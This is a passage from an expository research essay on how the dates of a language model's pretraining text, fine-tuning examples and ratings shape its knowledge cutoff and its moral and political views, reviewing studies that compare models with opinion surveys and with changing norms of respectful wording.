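The newer model is 0.04 closer to the 2025 public. That alone would not prove that the older one was stale, because the newer text might come from a more representative set of writers and match any year's public better. The first column checks for this. There the newer model is 0.01 further away, so the effect of the text's date is

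(0.86 − 0.82) − (0.85 − 0.86) = 0.05

If the newer text had only improved the match in general, both columns would have risen equally and the result would be zero. Over-representation of educated or prolific writers also cancels out if it affects both models' answers equally in both comparisons.

The real effect would probably be small, since even a perfect match to Gallup's 2022 moral list would score 0.94 against the 2026 public. It would help to choose some questions where opinion changed a lot, such as gambling or concern about AI, and some where it hardly changed, such as extramarital affairs. If the models differed as much on affairs as on gambling, the difference would not be due to staleness.

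Two models trained on identical text can also give different answers, because training is partly random. Suppose repeated runs vary by a standard deviation of 4 percentage points on a typical question. The difference between one model from each cutoff then has a standard deviation of 4 × √2 ≈ 5.7 points, about as large as most of the changes in opinion. Averaging eight runs for each cutoff reduces this to 4 × √(2/8) = 2 points.

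The researcher should survey the base models first, measuring the probability each assigns to every answer, then give both the same post-training and repeat the survey. If the base models' answers differed but the difference disappeared after post-training, the date of the pretraining text would matter little to users. A third model, trained on text up to 2025 with as much AI-written prose removed as possible, would help separate changes in human opinion from the influence of chatbots.

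None of the studies described so far reports such a test. Yakura and colleagues propose a series of models with cutoffs from 1900 to 2000, which would separate the effect of the date from a model's other properties, but they leave it to future work. Some existing models are close to what the experiment needs. Thomas, Block and Goldblum's yearly models, built to measure prediction error, run up to 2025. ChronoGPT has versions for 2021 and 2024, tuned on the same examples, although the later one was trained on more text. Kocur also describes TiMaGPT, a set of twelve small models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, built for forecasting. Surveying any of these models would take very little compute compared with training them.

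## Knowledge cutoffs and value cutoffs

A model's pretraining text, example answers, ratings and written principles can each have a different date. Its *value cutoff* is the date whose prevailing views are most similar to its answers on moral, political and social questions. This could match any of those dates or none. So far, researchers have measured such mismatches mainly for facts, which are easier to date than opinions.

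### Dating a model's facts

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) tested which version of a changing text a model predicts best. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, covering April 2016 to April 2023, and found the month whose versions each model predicted with the lowest perplexity. They called this month the model's *effective cutoff* for Wikipedia. The training data for RedPajama, an open model, included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the model best predicted the versions from mid-2019.

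More than 80 per cent of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data were versions from before 2023, so older copies outnumbered newer ones. Web crawls keep collecting old pages, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies that differ slightly. The developers of another model, FalconRW, excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the model still predicted versions from around January 2020 best because copies remained on other sites. Models trained on the Pile, a text collection, did match the date of its Wikipedia copy, March 2020, but its developers had deliberately included that copy three times. When developers removed the repeats, the effective cutoff moved earlier.

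A model may know several answers to a question, and post-training can change which one it gives. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of about 20,000 questions that had each had at least five different answers since 2000. Llama 2's training text ran to September 2022, but its answers matched 2019 best. Fine-tuning it on 5,000 answers that were correct for 2022 improved its score for that year by up to 62 per cent, although the questions never mentioned a date. The model already had some chance of getting these examples right, so the fine-tuning mostly changed which of its existing answers it preferred. Fine-tuning it towards 2010 instead made it 2.8 times as good at giving that year's answers.

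The knowledge cutoff a developer states and the one a model gives when asked can both be wrong. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) tested models on 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and used a statistical method to find the dates at which their scores dropped. OpenAI stated a cutoff of July 2024 for its open model GPT-OSS-120B, but the model's scores dropped in September 2023, and its own answer was September 2021. For xAI's Grok-4, the measured drop in late 2024 agreed with the developer's date, but the model's own answer was a year too early.

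Some models' scores dropped twice. Claude Sonnet 4's average score, out of 2, fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that these dates may correspond to different phases of training. However, the share of questions the model declined to answer also rose in February 2023, from 28.7 to 46.8 per cent. If a refusal scores zero, the average on the questions it answered was 1.75 both before and after. The model may have had less text about events after that date, or post-training may have made it more cautious about them. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

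### The year a model implies and the year it states

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, separated the effects of pretraining and post-training on the year a model treats as current. It first tested verb tense by giving models the words "In 1960 there", then "In 1961 there" and so on, and comparing the probability of a past verb ("was", "were") with that of a present or future one ("is", "are", "will"). It took the first year for which the past tense was less likely as the model's implied current year. Across 13 base models, this year differed from the pretraining cutoff by an average of 0.85 years, compared with 2.7 years for Cheng and colleagues' Wikipedia method.

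The implied year comes from the pretraining text. OLMo 2, a family of open models, has two pretraining stages, a long one on general web text and then a smaller one on selected, higher-quality text. The second stage moved the implied year from 2021 to 2023 in the 1-billion-parameter model and from 2022 to 2024 in the 7-billion-parameter model. It then stayed about the same through post-training. Counts of how often each year appeared with each tense in samples of the training text moved in the same direction.

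The researchers used ten prompts, such as a request for a story that begins with the current year, to find which year a model gives. Before post-training, the smaller OLMo 2 model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After supervised fine-tuning, it answered 2023 every time, the most common year in the fine-tuning data. The researchers then retrained it with 200 added to every year in those examples. It gave the year as 2223, but its verb tenses still implied 2022.

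They also tried to change the date with a *system prompt*, text that a developer places before the conversation. They fine-tuned the smaller OLMo 2 with a system prompt giving the year as 2023, then replaced 2023 with each year from 1900 to 2250. The model stated the new year correctly in 94.6 per cent of cases, but its implied year matched in only 1.7 per cent and always stayed between 2019 and 2030. Directly editing the model's internal numbers could change either the stated year or the implied year, but no single edit changed both.

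Those two percentages come from one small model, and results for other models varied widely. With a date in the system prompt, the 9-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5 both always stated the right year, but the smaller model implied it in 1 per cent of cases and the larger in 53 per cent. A gap between the stated and implied years is common, but it may be smaller in some larger models.

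Estimating a cutoff from verb tense also makes a model look more current than it is. For the smaller OLMo 2, tense gives 2023, while the Wikipedia method gives October 2018. The likely reason is that almost nobody puts 2022 in the past tense until 2022 is over, so tense reveals the latest text in the corpus even if there is little of it. The Wikipedia estimate depends on versions from every year, and the older ones are more numerous. When van Adrichem and colleagues asked base versions of OLMo 2 for facts such as the most recent Olympic host or Nobel laureate, 81 per cent of the answers were real but out of date and only 4 per cent were current. Opinions are probably more like these facts than like tense, because a sentence approving or disapproving of births outside marriage usually carries no year, so one from the 2000s counts as much as one from 2021.

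### Whether values have layers too

The results on dates suggest a hypothesis about values that van Adrichem and colleagues did not test. The positions a model states when asked for its view may date mainly from post-training, while its habits of framing may date from pretraining. Framing means what a model mentions unasked, what it treats as normal and what it treats as needing explanation.

The mathematics of preference optimisation gives one reason to expect this. In the standard version, training rewards answers that score well but penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. From the formula for the ideal result, which Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) set out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, it follows that for any two answers A and B to the same request,

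odds of A over B after training = odds before × exp(β × (score of A − score of B))

where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose a model is twice as likely to write a speech for a new mother that mentions her husband as one that doesn't. If raters find both speeches equally good, the scores are equal, the exponential is 1, and the odds stay at 2 to 1. If raters prefer the speech without a husband by one point and β is 2, the odds become 2 × exp(−2) ≈ 0.27, or nearly 4 to 1 the other way. Ratings change only what raters notice and care about. They are likely to notice a verdict on abortion, and may well not notice a husband.

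This argument covers only preference optimisation. Supervised fine-tuning comes earlier, and its example answers also teach emphasis, whether or not anyone noticed it. The "odds before" in the formula may therefore already reflect when those answers were written.

### How much post-training changes opinions

Post-training changes the answers models give to direct political questions. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports that the share of "yes" answers to 1,222 items fell after instruction tuning, from 65 to 46 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 70 to 53 per cent for the 70-billion version. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) found that the share of neutral answers rose in all three model families it compared, from 3 to 22 per cent for Gemma, 0 to 11 for Llama and 5 to 16 for Qwen. A 19-point change from post-training is far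 larger than the average change on Gallup's moral list since 2022.

Some of that change reflects how badly base models answer questions. The base version of OLMo answered "no" to all 1,222 items, so its political leanings can't be inferred from its answers. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites a finding that surveys cannot measure the leanings of base models because their answers vary too much with the wording of the prompt.

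Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, avoided this problem by comparing only post-trained models. They chose survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, then fine-tuned 11 copies of a Llama base model on different mixtures of the two parties' answers. Among answers that matched either party, the share matching Democrats ranged from 0 to 99 per cent, depending on the mixture. When a mixture favoured one party, the model's answers favoured that party even more strongly. Answers to questions not covered in training shifted in the same direction, but less.

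The order of training matters as well. A second round of fine-tuning on balanced examples brought all 11 copies back to roughly even, but a round of balanced preference optimisation with DPO, a common method, left them close to where they had started. A developer who fine-tunes on examples from 2023 and then adds ratings from 2025 may end up with a model that still mostly states the views of 2023.

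Updating a model through ratings is also difficult because the paired answers in standard preference datasets express similar values. To get around this, Bhatia and colleagues built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. Training on these pairs with one method, DPO, raised one model's support for immigration by 53 percentage points. Another method, PPO, left it unchanged, apparently because PPO penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point. Ratings from 2025 can therefore update a model to the views of 2025 only if the raters chose between answers with different views and the training method allows the model's views to change.

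The evidence counts against a clean division between stated positions and framing. Ceron and colleagues detected stated positions in OLMo 3's base model, so these do not come from post-training alone. Dierking and colleagues found that post-training can affect much more than answers to direct questions. They used only multiple-choice questions to train three models to pick one side of everyday dilemmas, such as the individualist option over the collectivist one. The models then favoured that side on topics left out of training, and when they answered in their own words. This makes a sharp boundary less likely, but the researchers rated only which side those answers took, so the experiment does not show whether emphasis changed too.

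*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compares the internals of Llama 3.1 before and after post-training. Tam had already found a direction in the model's internal numbers that separates Republican from Democratic tweets, and used it to score 84 unfinished sentences. Post-training shrank the range of scores to less than a quarter of its earlier width, and the answers became balanced summaries. But the direction remained, and earlier work had shown that shifting the model's internal numbers along it could still produce partisan text. This supports the idea that pretrained attitudes remain in the model even when its answers are neutral.

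However, Tam's examples also show post-training changing how a model frames a subject. Given the opening "The Heritage Foundation promotes", the base model continued in the Foundation's own voice, while the tuned model introduced it as a conservative think tank and listed its positions. Developers had good reason to care about that difference because the topic is openly political. The layered hypothesis is more plausible for framing that nobody thinks of as political, but few of Tam's prompts could reveal such framing.

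Pretraining can also affect the ratings stage, because the scoring function that stands in for human raters is usually a language model too. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared scoring models that had learned from identical human ratings but started from different base models. When scoring one-word answers to what the greatest thing ever is, a model built on Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest, while one built on Gemma favored versions of "Love". More ratings narrowed the gap, but it took about 100,000 comparisons to largely remove it, and even then a gap remained between Qwen and the other two. These differences are between model families rather than years, but a scoring model that starts from 2021 text and learns from 2025 ratings could likewise retain some of the attitudes of 2021.

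### What would confirm or refute the hypothesis

A direct test would extend the two-cutoff experiment to four models, one for each combination of two pretraining cutoffs and two sets of examples and ratings. The researcher would ask each model for its view on a topic such as births outside marriage. Separately, the researcher would give each model ordinary tasks involving a pregnancy and count how often it brings up marriage unprompted. The percentages here are invented to show the pattern the hypothesis predicts.

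| Pretraining text ends | Examples and ratings from | Calls it acceptable when asked | Mentions marriage unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2021 | 70 | 30 |
| 2021 | 2025 | 60 | 30 |
| 2025 | 2021 | 70 | 40 |
| 2025 | 2025 | 60 | 40 |

Under the hypothesis, stated views change only with the date of the ratings, and unprompted mentions change only with the date of the pretraining text. If the models with 2025 ratings mentioned marriage more often regardless of their pretraining text, post-training would also be affecting emphasis. If models with the same ratings stated different views depending on their pretraining text, post-training would not have replaced the pretrained view. A mixed result is quite possible, and the sizes of the two effects would then matter more than whether the hypothesis is strictly true.

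The ratings are the hardest part to get right. Preference data from about 2022 still exists, but its raters differ from today's in more than when they worked. The same problem affected Dutta and colleagues' toxicity ratings. One solution is to have today's raters follow written descriptions of the views common in each year. That would test whether post-training can set the date a model's values reflect, but not whether ratings based on raters' own views do so.

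A test requiring fewer resources would use one model with saved copies from every training stage, such as OLMo 2. Its implied year changed during the second pretraining stage and then stayed the same, while its stated year settled only during fine-tuning. If the model's emphasis followed the same pattern as its implied year, and its stated opinions followed the same pattern as its stated year, the parallel with dates would be much stronger. Because base models answer surveys so erratically, researchers should measure the probabilities they assign to different continuations of a text, using many wordings. The terms a model uses for groups of people could be another measure.

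### One model with three dates

Suppose a model has pretraining text to 2021, raters from 2025 and written principles from 2026. In late 2026, a user asks which country won the most recent men's football World Cup. The answer depends on the pretraining text, so the model is likely to name France, the 2018 winner, or perhaps Germany, the 2014 winner, because the text contains more of the older reports. A system prompt giving the year as 2026 could help the model infer that it has missed two tournaments, but not who won them. The principles might include an instruction to admit that its information is old. The model could name Argentina, the 2022 winner, only if an example answer or a comparison had included that fact.

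The user then asks whether it is wrong to have a baby outside marriage. All three dates can affect the answer. If the principles include a rule against taking sides on contested moral questions, the model will probably set out both views without giving a verdict. None of the experiments described above trained a model on written principles, so it is uncertain how reliably the model would comply. If the principles don't cover the question, the verdict should lean towards what the 2025 raters preferred, provided that they compared answers with different verdicts. Otherwise it depends first on the example answers and then on the pretraining text. Whatever the verdict, the arguments the model offers for either side come largely from writing up to 2021. Even a verdict that matched the raters' preferences might not match the views of the 2025 public, because raters are not a random sample of the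 public.

Finally, the user asks for a checklist for a friend who is expecting a baby, and says nothing about a partner. The model's checklist may or may not include telling the father, call that person a husband, or add advice for single parents. The principles are unlikely to cover this. Raters comparing two checklists would probably judge them on whether the medical advice was sound and the list was complete, so their ratings would barely change the odds of mentioning a husband. The pretraining text then has the most influence, unless the example answers included many similar lists. Since that text spans decades, the habit of mentioning a husband may be older than 2021. A survey of only direct moral questions would not detect this habit, and could give the model a value cutoff of 2025.

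## Released models compared with surveys from different years

Anyone can compare a released model's answers with surveys from different years, whereas few people can retrain it on text with a different end date. A model with outdated views should match older surveys better than newer ones, or do worst on questions where opinion has moved since its training text was written. Most researchers who make these comparisons ask the model to predict how people would answer rather than to give its own opinion. These tests cover only part of value staleness, because a model could describe today's public accurately and still give dated advice.

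### GPT-3.5 and a survey from the following year

*Demonstrations of the Potential of AI-based Political Issue Polling* (Sanders, Ulinich and Schneier, 2023) tested whether a chatbot could substitute for an opinion poll. The test is also a natural experiment on an old model, because it compared GPT-3.5, whose training text ended in September 2021, with the Cooperative Election Study, an online survey of about 60,000 Americans conducted in autumn 2022. Between those dates, the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion and Russia invaded Ukraine.

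The researchers asked GPT-3.5 to write a letter to a newspaper in the voice of someone with a given ideology, age, gender and race, and to rate the writer's position as a number. They collected 100 letters on each of seven questions for each of 80 combinations of those traits. The 56,000 letters cost about $18. They then averaged the positions within five ideological groups, from very liberal to very conservative, and compared the averages with the survey. The error column shows the average gap as a percentage of the survey's figure.

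| Question | Correlation across ideological groups (%) | Average error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ban abortion in all circumstances | 98 | 6 |
| Approve of the Supreme Court | 97 | about 10 or less |
| Feel safe around the police | 93 | 38 |
| Background checks for gun buyers under 21 | 91 | 29 |
| Produce more fossil fuel | 86 | 23 |
| Let states import prescription drugs | 67 | 31 |

Each correlation is based on five points, and a high correlation means only that the groups' positions rise and fall together in the model and the survey. On the police, GPT-3.5 ranked the groups correctly but greatly exaggerated how unsafe liberals feel. On guns and drug imports, its answers split sharply between liberals and conservatives, while real opinion changes gradually. Its answers also didn't show that older people feel safer around the police than younger people do. None of these errors appears to result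 from the model's age.

The seventh question was whether the United States should stay out of the response to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. In the survey, most people of every ideology rejected staying out. GPT-3.5's answers showed much less support for involvement, with opposition among the very liberal people it simulated. In one letter, it wrote as a young liberal man that America should not act as the world's police force. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the model was extending the left's opposition to earlier wars, such as the Iraq War. Its training text covered Russia's seizure of Crimea and the 2021 troop build-up, but not the invasion, the reports of atrocities or President Biden's support for Ukraine.

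Part of the gap in overall support may come from how the researchers coded the survey. Respondents could tick a box marked "Should not get involved", and the researchers counted an unticked box as strong disagreement. Some people who left it blank may have had no firm view. But this doesn't explain why the model predicted that very liberal people in particular would be opposed.

The Supreme Court's abortion ruling came nine months after GPT-3.5's training text ended and was one of the biggest political stories of the year, yet the model's figures for approval of the Court were close to the survey's. People reacted to the ruling roughly as older writing would have suggested, so the old pattern still gave the right answer. The old pattern failed for the invasion of Ukraine, which led many liberals to support American involvement in a foreign conflict. Old text seems to be most misleading when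 an event rearranges political alliances, and much less so when a major event leaves them unchanged.

That conclusion depends on one wrong answer from one model. A proper test would need several events of each kind and a similar model trained on later text. A follow-up, *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026), doesn't quite provide this. It put 84 questions from the same 2022 survey to GPT-4o-mini, whose training text runs to October 2023, but the survey's results came out in March 2023, so the model may have learned some of them directly. In 77 per cent of cases, asking the model for the percentage of a group that would choose each answer gave a closer match than having it imitate individuals and collecting their answers, mainly because the imitated individuals agreed with each other too much.

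### Three waves of the World Values Survey

Another approach is to compare the same model answers with surveys from different years. The World Values Survey polls people in dozens of countries on politics, religion and morals every few years, and repeats many of its questions. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) used 75 questions that appear in its fifth (2005–2009), sixth (2010–2014) and seventh (2017–2022) waves. They had models estimate the percentage of people who would choose each option, then calculated the alignment score for each wave. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, both scored highest on the latest wave. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because recent raters shaped the models' answers and the internet holds more writing from recent years.

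If the result is right, these models' values are more recent than the 2000s. But it can't show whether they reflect changes in people's values since 2022, because the seventh wave's fieldwork ended that year. Both models came out in 2025, when the latest survey in the comparison was at least three years old.

The choice of countries also favours the latest wave. Using seventh-wave data, Liu and colleagues measured how well the average of all countries' answers matched each country. For each model, they kept only the countries where the model's own score came within 0.02 of the average's score. The model fell well short of this standard for most countries, so the rule mainly selected countries that the model happened to match well in that wave.

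A hypothetical example shows how this could create a trend. Suppose a model's true alignment with every country is 0.86 in all three waves, and each measured score has random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The countries that score above 0.89 in the last wave will average about 0.91 in that wave, but only 0.86 in the two earlier ones. The model would seem to match recent opinion better even though its true alignment had not changed. The real effect is probably smaller, because a model that matches a country well in one wave is likely to match it well in the others.

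### How far behind are newer models?

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) avoided that problem in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* by choosing 40 countries according to how often the World Values Survey had covered them. They asked four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash) ten questions on subjects such as national pride and the qualities children should learn. They combined the answers into a position on a map with two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression.

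When the researchers named a country but no year, each model's position was on average closest to the latest survey wave. But among the 36 countries whose values had measurably changed, the latest wave was the best match for 36 per cent of them with Claude, 42 per cent with GPT and about 57 per cent with Gemini and Qwen. The best-matching wave was on average 4.5 years older than the latest one for Gemini, 4.7 for Qwen, 6.0 for GPT and 7.0 for Claude.

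These lags probably overstate how old the models' views are. A model can't match a wave later than the latest, so any error that changes the best match makes the model look older. Most of the countries had three waves and the rest had four, so a model that matched waves at random would be about 1.2 waves behind on average. The four models were 0.67 to 0.97 waves behind. Qwen's measured lag of almost five years is especially hard to read as a sign of age, because nearly every country moved towards secular and self-expression values over the period, and Qwen on average placed countries further along both scales than the latest survey did.

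*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with 408 questions from surveys in 72 countries between 1985 and 2022. When the prompt named no year, the newest survey was the closest match in only 46 to 48 per cent of cases for all six models, which included GPT-5.4. This is weak evidence of staleness, because chance would produce a similar result. For Llama 3.3, the newest survey was closest 55 per cent of the time when there were two surveys to choose from, compared with 50 per cent by chance, and 36 per cent of the time when there were three or more, compared with 31 per cent by chance. The models' answers lean only slightly towards the present.

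### Predicting change

Both teams also asked the models about specific years, and the models' answers changed less between years than the survey results did. Saha and colleagues measured each shift in opinion with the same distance used in the alignment score, scaled from 0 to 1. In Bangladesh, the share of people who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70 to 39 per cent between 1996 and 2018, a shift of about 0.25. For shifts of 0.20 or more, the models that changed their prediction at all typically captured 26 to 40 per cent of the real change.

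In both studies, telling a model the year of the latest survey barely improved its match with that survey. This fits the earlier finding that a date in the system prompt changes the year a model states much more reliably than the year its verb tenses imply. But naming an older year helped somewhat where opinion had changed a lot.

Where opinion had shifted by at least 0.10, the models predicted the right direction in 94 per cent of cases about the family, but in only about half of cases about democracy or social inequality. In many of the cases they got wrong, they predicted no change. Daryani and colleagues also identified six countries whose values had moved one way and then turned back, which gave 24 combinations of country and model. The models reproduced both the turn and at least half of the movement in only four. A model like this might be slow to reflect a reversal such as the recent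 fall in American support for same-sex marriage, even if its training text included some evidence of it.

None of these studies measures that directly, because the World Values Survey had not yet released its eighth wave when Saha and colleagues published their results in October 2026.

### An election and a trade survey

*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) uses more recent opinion data, though about candidates rather than values. It draws on a collection of questions put to language models almost daily during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The models had to predict what percentage of voters would say they had a favourable opinion of Kamala Harris and of Donald Trump. The study compares these predictions with five polls taken between July and October.

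All nine model versions that gave usable answers overestimated how many people viewed Harris favourably. The median prediction was about 60 per cent, 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted well over 80 per cent. Errors about Trump were smaller, usually 5 to 10 points, and the predictions were too high compared with some polls and too low compared with others. Versions with internet access were no more accurate overall, so a lack of recent information can't be the only cause.

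Parikh and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on text from an unrepresentative set of writers, and that this text contained much less about Harris as a candidate than about Trump. Old text could explain the error only if the public had once liked Harris much more than it did in 2024, and the study includes no earlier polls that would show this. Opinions of a candidate can also change within weeks, so a failure to predict them is weak evidence about slower changes in moral views.

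Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, looked for ageing over a longer period and found none. They had seven models predict the results of annual surveys of computer-security staff from 2017 to 2025, except 2020. They included GPT-3.5 because its training text ended in 2021, so its predictions should have matched later surveys less well if age mattered. Every model's predictions matched the surveys poorly in every year, with no trend and no drop after the model's cutoff.

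This is weak evidence against staleness, because a model that never described the profession well has little accuracy to lose as the profession changes. The surveys also mostly covered working practices, such as staffing, automation and how teams handle alerts, rather than values. The comparison does show that a model whose agreement with surveys stays level over time could be either consistently wrong or consistently accurate.

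### The size of staleness beside other errors

The alignment score puts the effect of time on the same scale as a model's other errors. If a model matched the 71 per cent of Americans who supported same-sex marriage in 2022, and support is now 65 per cent, its score on a two-option question falls by 0.06, because 6 per cent of answers have moved the full length of the scale. In the main test by Liu and colleagues, which used 144 questions from the seventh wave, GPT-5 had the highest average score across 66 countries, at 0.86. That is about 0.14 below a perfect score, a gap more than twice the effect of the six-point shift.

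| What is being compared | Distance from a perfect score |
|---|---|
| Six-point shift on a two-option question | 0.06 |
| Six-point shift between neighbouring options on a four-option question | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and the United States | 0.10 |
| GPT-5, average across 66 countries | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and Egypt | 0.21 |

The shifts that Saha and colleagues measured support the same conclusion. They compared the oldest and newest surveys for each question and country, often a decade or more apart, and 79 per cent of the shifts were smaller than 0.10. A model that perfectly matched a country's older survey and never changed would usually be closer to its newer survey than GPT-5 was to the average country.

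The comparison is rough, partly because GPT-5 gave one set of answers without being told which country they were for, and no single set can match both Egypt and the United States. Some of the 0.14 gap therefore reflects disagreement between countries. The gap is smaller for Americans alone, at 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1. Gong and colleagues found an average gap of 0.09 for GPT-4o-mini on a closely related measure, after telling the model which group of Americans to describe. A shift of 0.06 is more than half the size of either model's total error for Americans.

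The two numbers also come from different kinds of question. The six-point shift comes from one American question with two options, while GPT-5's average covers questions on many subjects, with scales of different lengths. On a longer scale, the same number of people changing their minds can have a much smaller effect on the result.

The 0.06 is also not part of the 0.14, because the surveys behind GPT-5's score ended in 2022 and its shortfall therefore includes none of the change in opinion since then. That change could add to the existing error or, where the public has moved towards the model's answers, reduce it.

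## Changing norms of respectful wording as a sign of age

Comparing a model's answers with surveys shows its age only indirectly, by finding the year whose percentages they match best. Its words for people and groups are easier to observe. Organisations announce changes of wording publicly, often on a known date. Anyone can then count how often a model writes "whitelist", the older name for a list of permitted users, and how often the newer "allowlist". Counting words in ordinary output also picks up habits that direct moral questions miss.

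### Newsroom rules with dates

The Associated Press, a news agency, publishes the *AP Stylebook*, a usage guide that many American newsrooms follow. The table lists some of its recent changes. Poynter, a journalism institute, reported the changes up to 2025, and ACES, a society of editors, reported the 2026 changes in *AP announces stylebook changes; “healthcare” tops list* (2026).

| Edition or announcement | Change |
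|---|---|
| June 2022 | Capital D in "Deaf" for the culture or community; "they" wherever possible for people who use it; no "childless" or "child-free" |
| March 2023 | "LGBTQ" becomes "LGBTQ+" |
| May 2024 | New chapter on criminal justice, with over 50 entries on terms |
| January 2025 | "Denali" becomes "Mount McKinley"; "Gulf of Mexico" stays |
| May 2026 | Separate entry for "Native Americans, Indigenous people/peoples"; "woke" no longer labelled slang; "health care" becomes "healthcare" |

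A model whose training text ended in 2021 can't have learned any of these rules, but it may still use the newer forms. Some writers capitalised "Deaf" long before 2022, so a single use of the capital letter doesn't indicate a model's age. The useful evidence is how often each form appears in the model's output.

The date of a rule may also differ from when usage changed. The guide's editor, Anna Jo Bratton, told ACES that the AP usually leaves an entry alone unless the reasons for changing it are overwhelming, and that most writers already preferred "healthcare". The AP's rule on that word came late in a long change in usage. The AP can also change a rule in the opposite direction from public attitudes. It added the plus sign to "LGBTQ" while Americans' acceptance of gay or lesbian relations was falling.

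### Old names in open-source code

Software projects keep their past versions, which gives an unusually complete record of wording. Programmers long used "master" and "slave" for a controlling device and the devices it controls, but since 2020 many projects have tried to replace such terms. Tan, Rahman and Tan (2026) measured this progress in *From Codebases to LLMs*. They scanned 461 actively maintained repositories for terms flagged by the Inclusive Naming Initiative, an industry group that the Linux Foundation helped to start. Each repository holds code and documents for a project under the foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software.

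Flagged terms appeared in 446 of the repositories. In 62.7 per cent, a top-priority term was part of an identifier, the name of something in the code such as a function or variable. The initiative wants terms in this tier replaced immediately. "Master" alone made up 64 per cent of the 133,541 matches. Only three repositories had an explicit commitment to the initiative's naming rules.

The figure of 62.7 per cent overstates how many projects have kept a name they could easily have changed, because the top tier includes "abort", which has no approved replacement and is the name of a standard command in the C programming language. "Abort" accounts for more than 70 per cent of the flagged identifiers in JavaScript and Rust projects.

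Tan and colleagues scanned year-end snapshots of 169 repositories that existed by 2018. Flagged terms fell by about 47 per cent, from 1.18 per 1,000 identifiers in the years to 2019 to 0.62 from 2022 onward. The rate fell in 125 of the 169 repositories. An easier method, which searched each project's history for the first appearance of terms still present today, showed a 2.7-fold increase because it missed every term that developers had since removed.

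Developers probably renamed many of the old terms, because the rate dropped sharply in 2020 and 2021 and has stayed near 0.60 since, whereas new code alone would probably have lowered it gradually. The 47 per cent fall in the rate doesn't mean that they renamed 47 per cent of the terms, though, because if a project doubles in size and its new code avoids the terms, the rate halves without any renaming.

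That timing limits how useful these terms are for estimating a model's age. They help to distinguish 2019 code from 2022 code, but hardly help to distinguish 2022 code from 2026 code. A corpus that ends in December 2021 already includes most of the change, although older code may still outnumber newer code in it.

### What the masking test measures

Tan and colleagues also tested whether current models still produce the old names. They chose 18 code functions whose names contained a top-priority term, hid the term wherever it occurred in the code, and asked each of four models for its three best guesses at the missing word. The prompt did not mention inclusive naming.

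The old term was among the three guesses in 61 to 83 per cent of cases, depending on the model. As a check, the researchers included four functions containing "abort" among the 18, because the surrounding code should leave little doubt about the answer. Every model found it within three guesses. The last two columns exclude those four functions. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Old term in top three, all 18 functions | Old term in top three, without "abort" | Old term guessed first, without "abort" |
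|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 71 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78 | 71 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83 | 79 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61 | 50 | 7 |

Excluding "abort", the models put the old term first in 15 of 56 attempts. Seven of those 15 came from two functions for hardware protocols in which, according to Tan and colleagues, "slave" has no neutral synonym. Where a newer name was available, the models usually chose it. None put "whitelist" first for a function that checks whether a host is on a permitted list.

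With only 14 functions left, a single one changes a model's score by 7 points. A more basic problem is that the models had to recover a hidden word, which was always the old one. A programmer who always writes "allowlist" but has read plenty of older code would sensibly include "whitelist" among three guesses. The top-three figures therefore show that the models know the old names, but not that they would use them in new code. The functions also came from public repositories, so the models may have seen the original names in training.

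The test can't date the models either, because it included no older ones for comparison. Their preference for newer names could come from recent code or from post-training. A researcher could find out which by giving the same new programming tasks to base and tuned models with different cutoffs and counting the names they choose.

### Words that gain ground and lose it again

A newer word is a useful sign of newer text only if its use keeps spreading. "Latinx", a gender-neutral alternative to "Latino" and "Latina", became much better known without becoming popular. Pew Research Center's *Latinx Awareness Has Doubled Among U.S. Hispanics Since 2019* (2024) reports a survey of 5,078 Hispanic adults in November 2023. The share who had heard of the word had risen from 23 to 47 per cent since 2019, but only 4 per cent had ever used it for themselves, compared with 3 per cent in 2019. Among those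 who knew the word, 75 per cent said people should not use it for the Hispanic or Latino population, up from 65 per cent.

This rise in opposition could have happened without anyone changing their mind, because twice as many people knew the word by 2023. Adults who knew the word and opposed it grew from about 15 per cent of all Hispanic adults (0.23 × 0.65) to 35 per cent (0.47 × 0.75). If everyone who knew the word in 2019 had kept the same view, opposition of about 85 per cent among those who learned it later would explain the whole increase.

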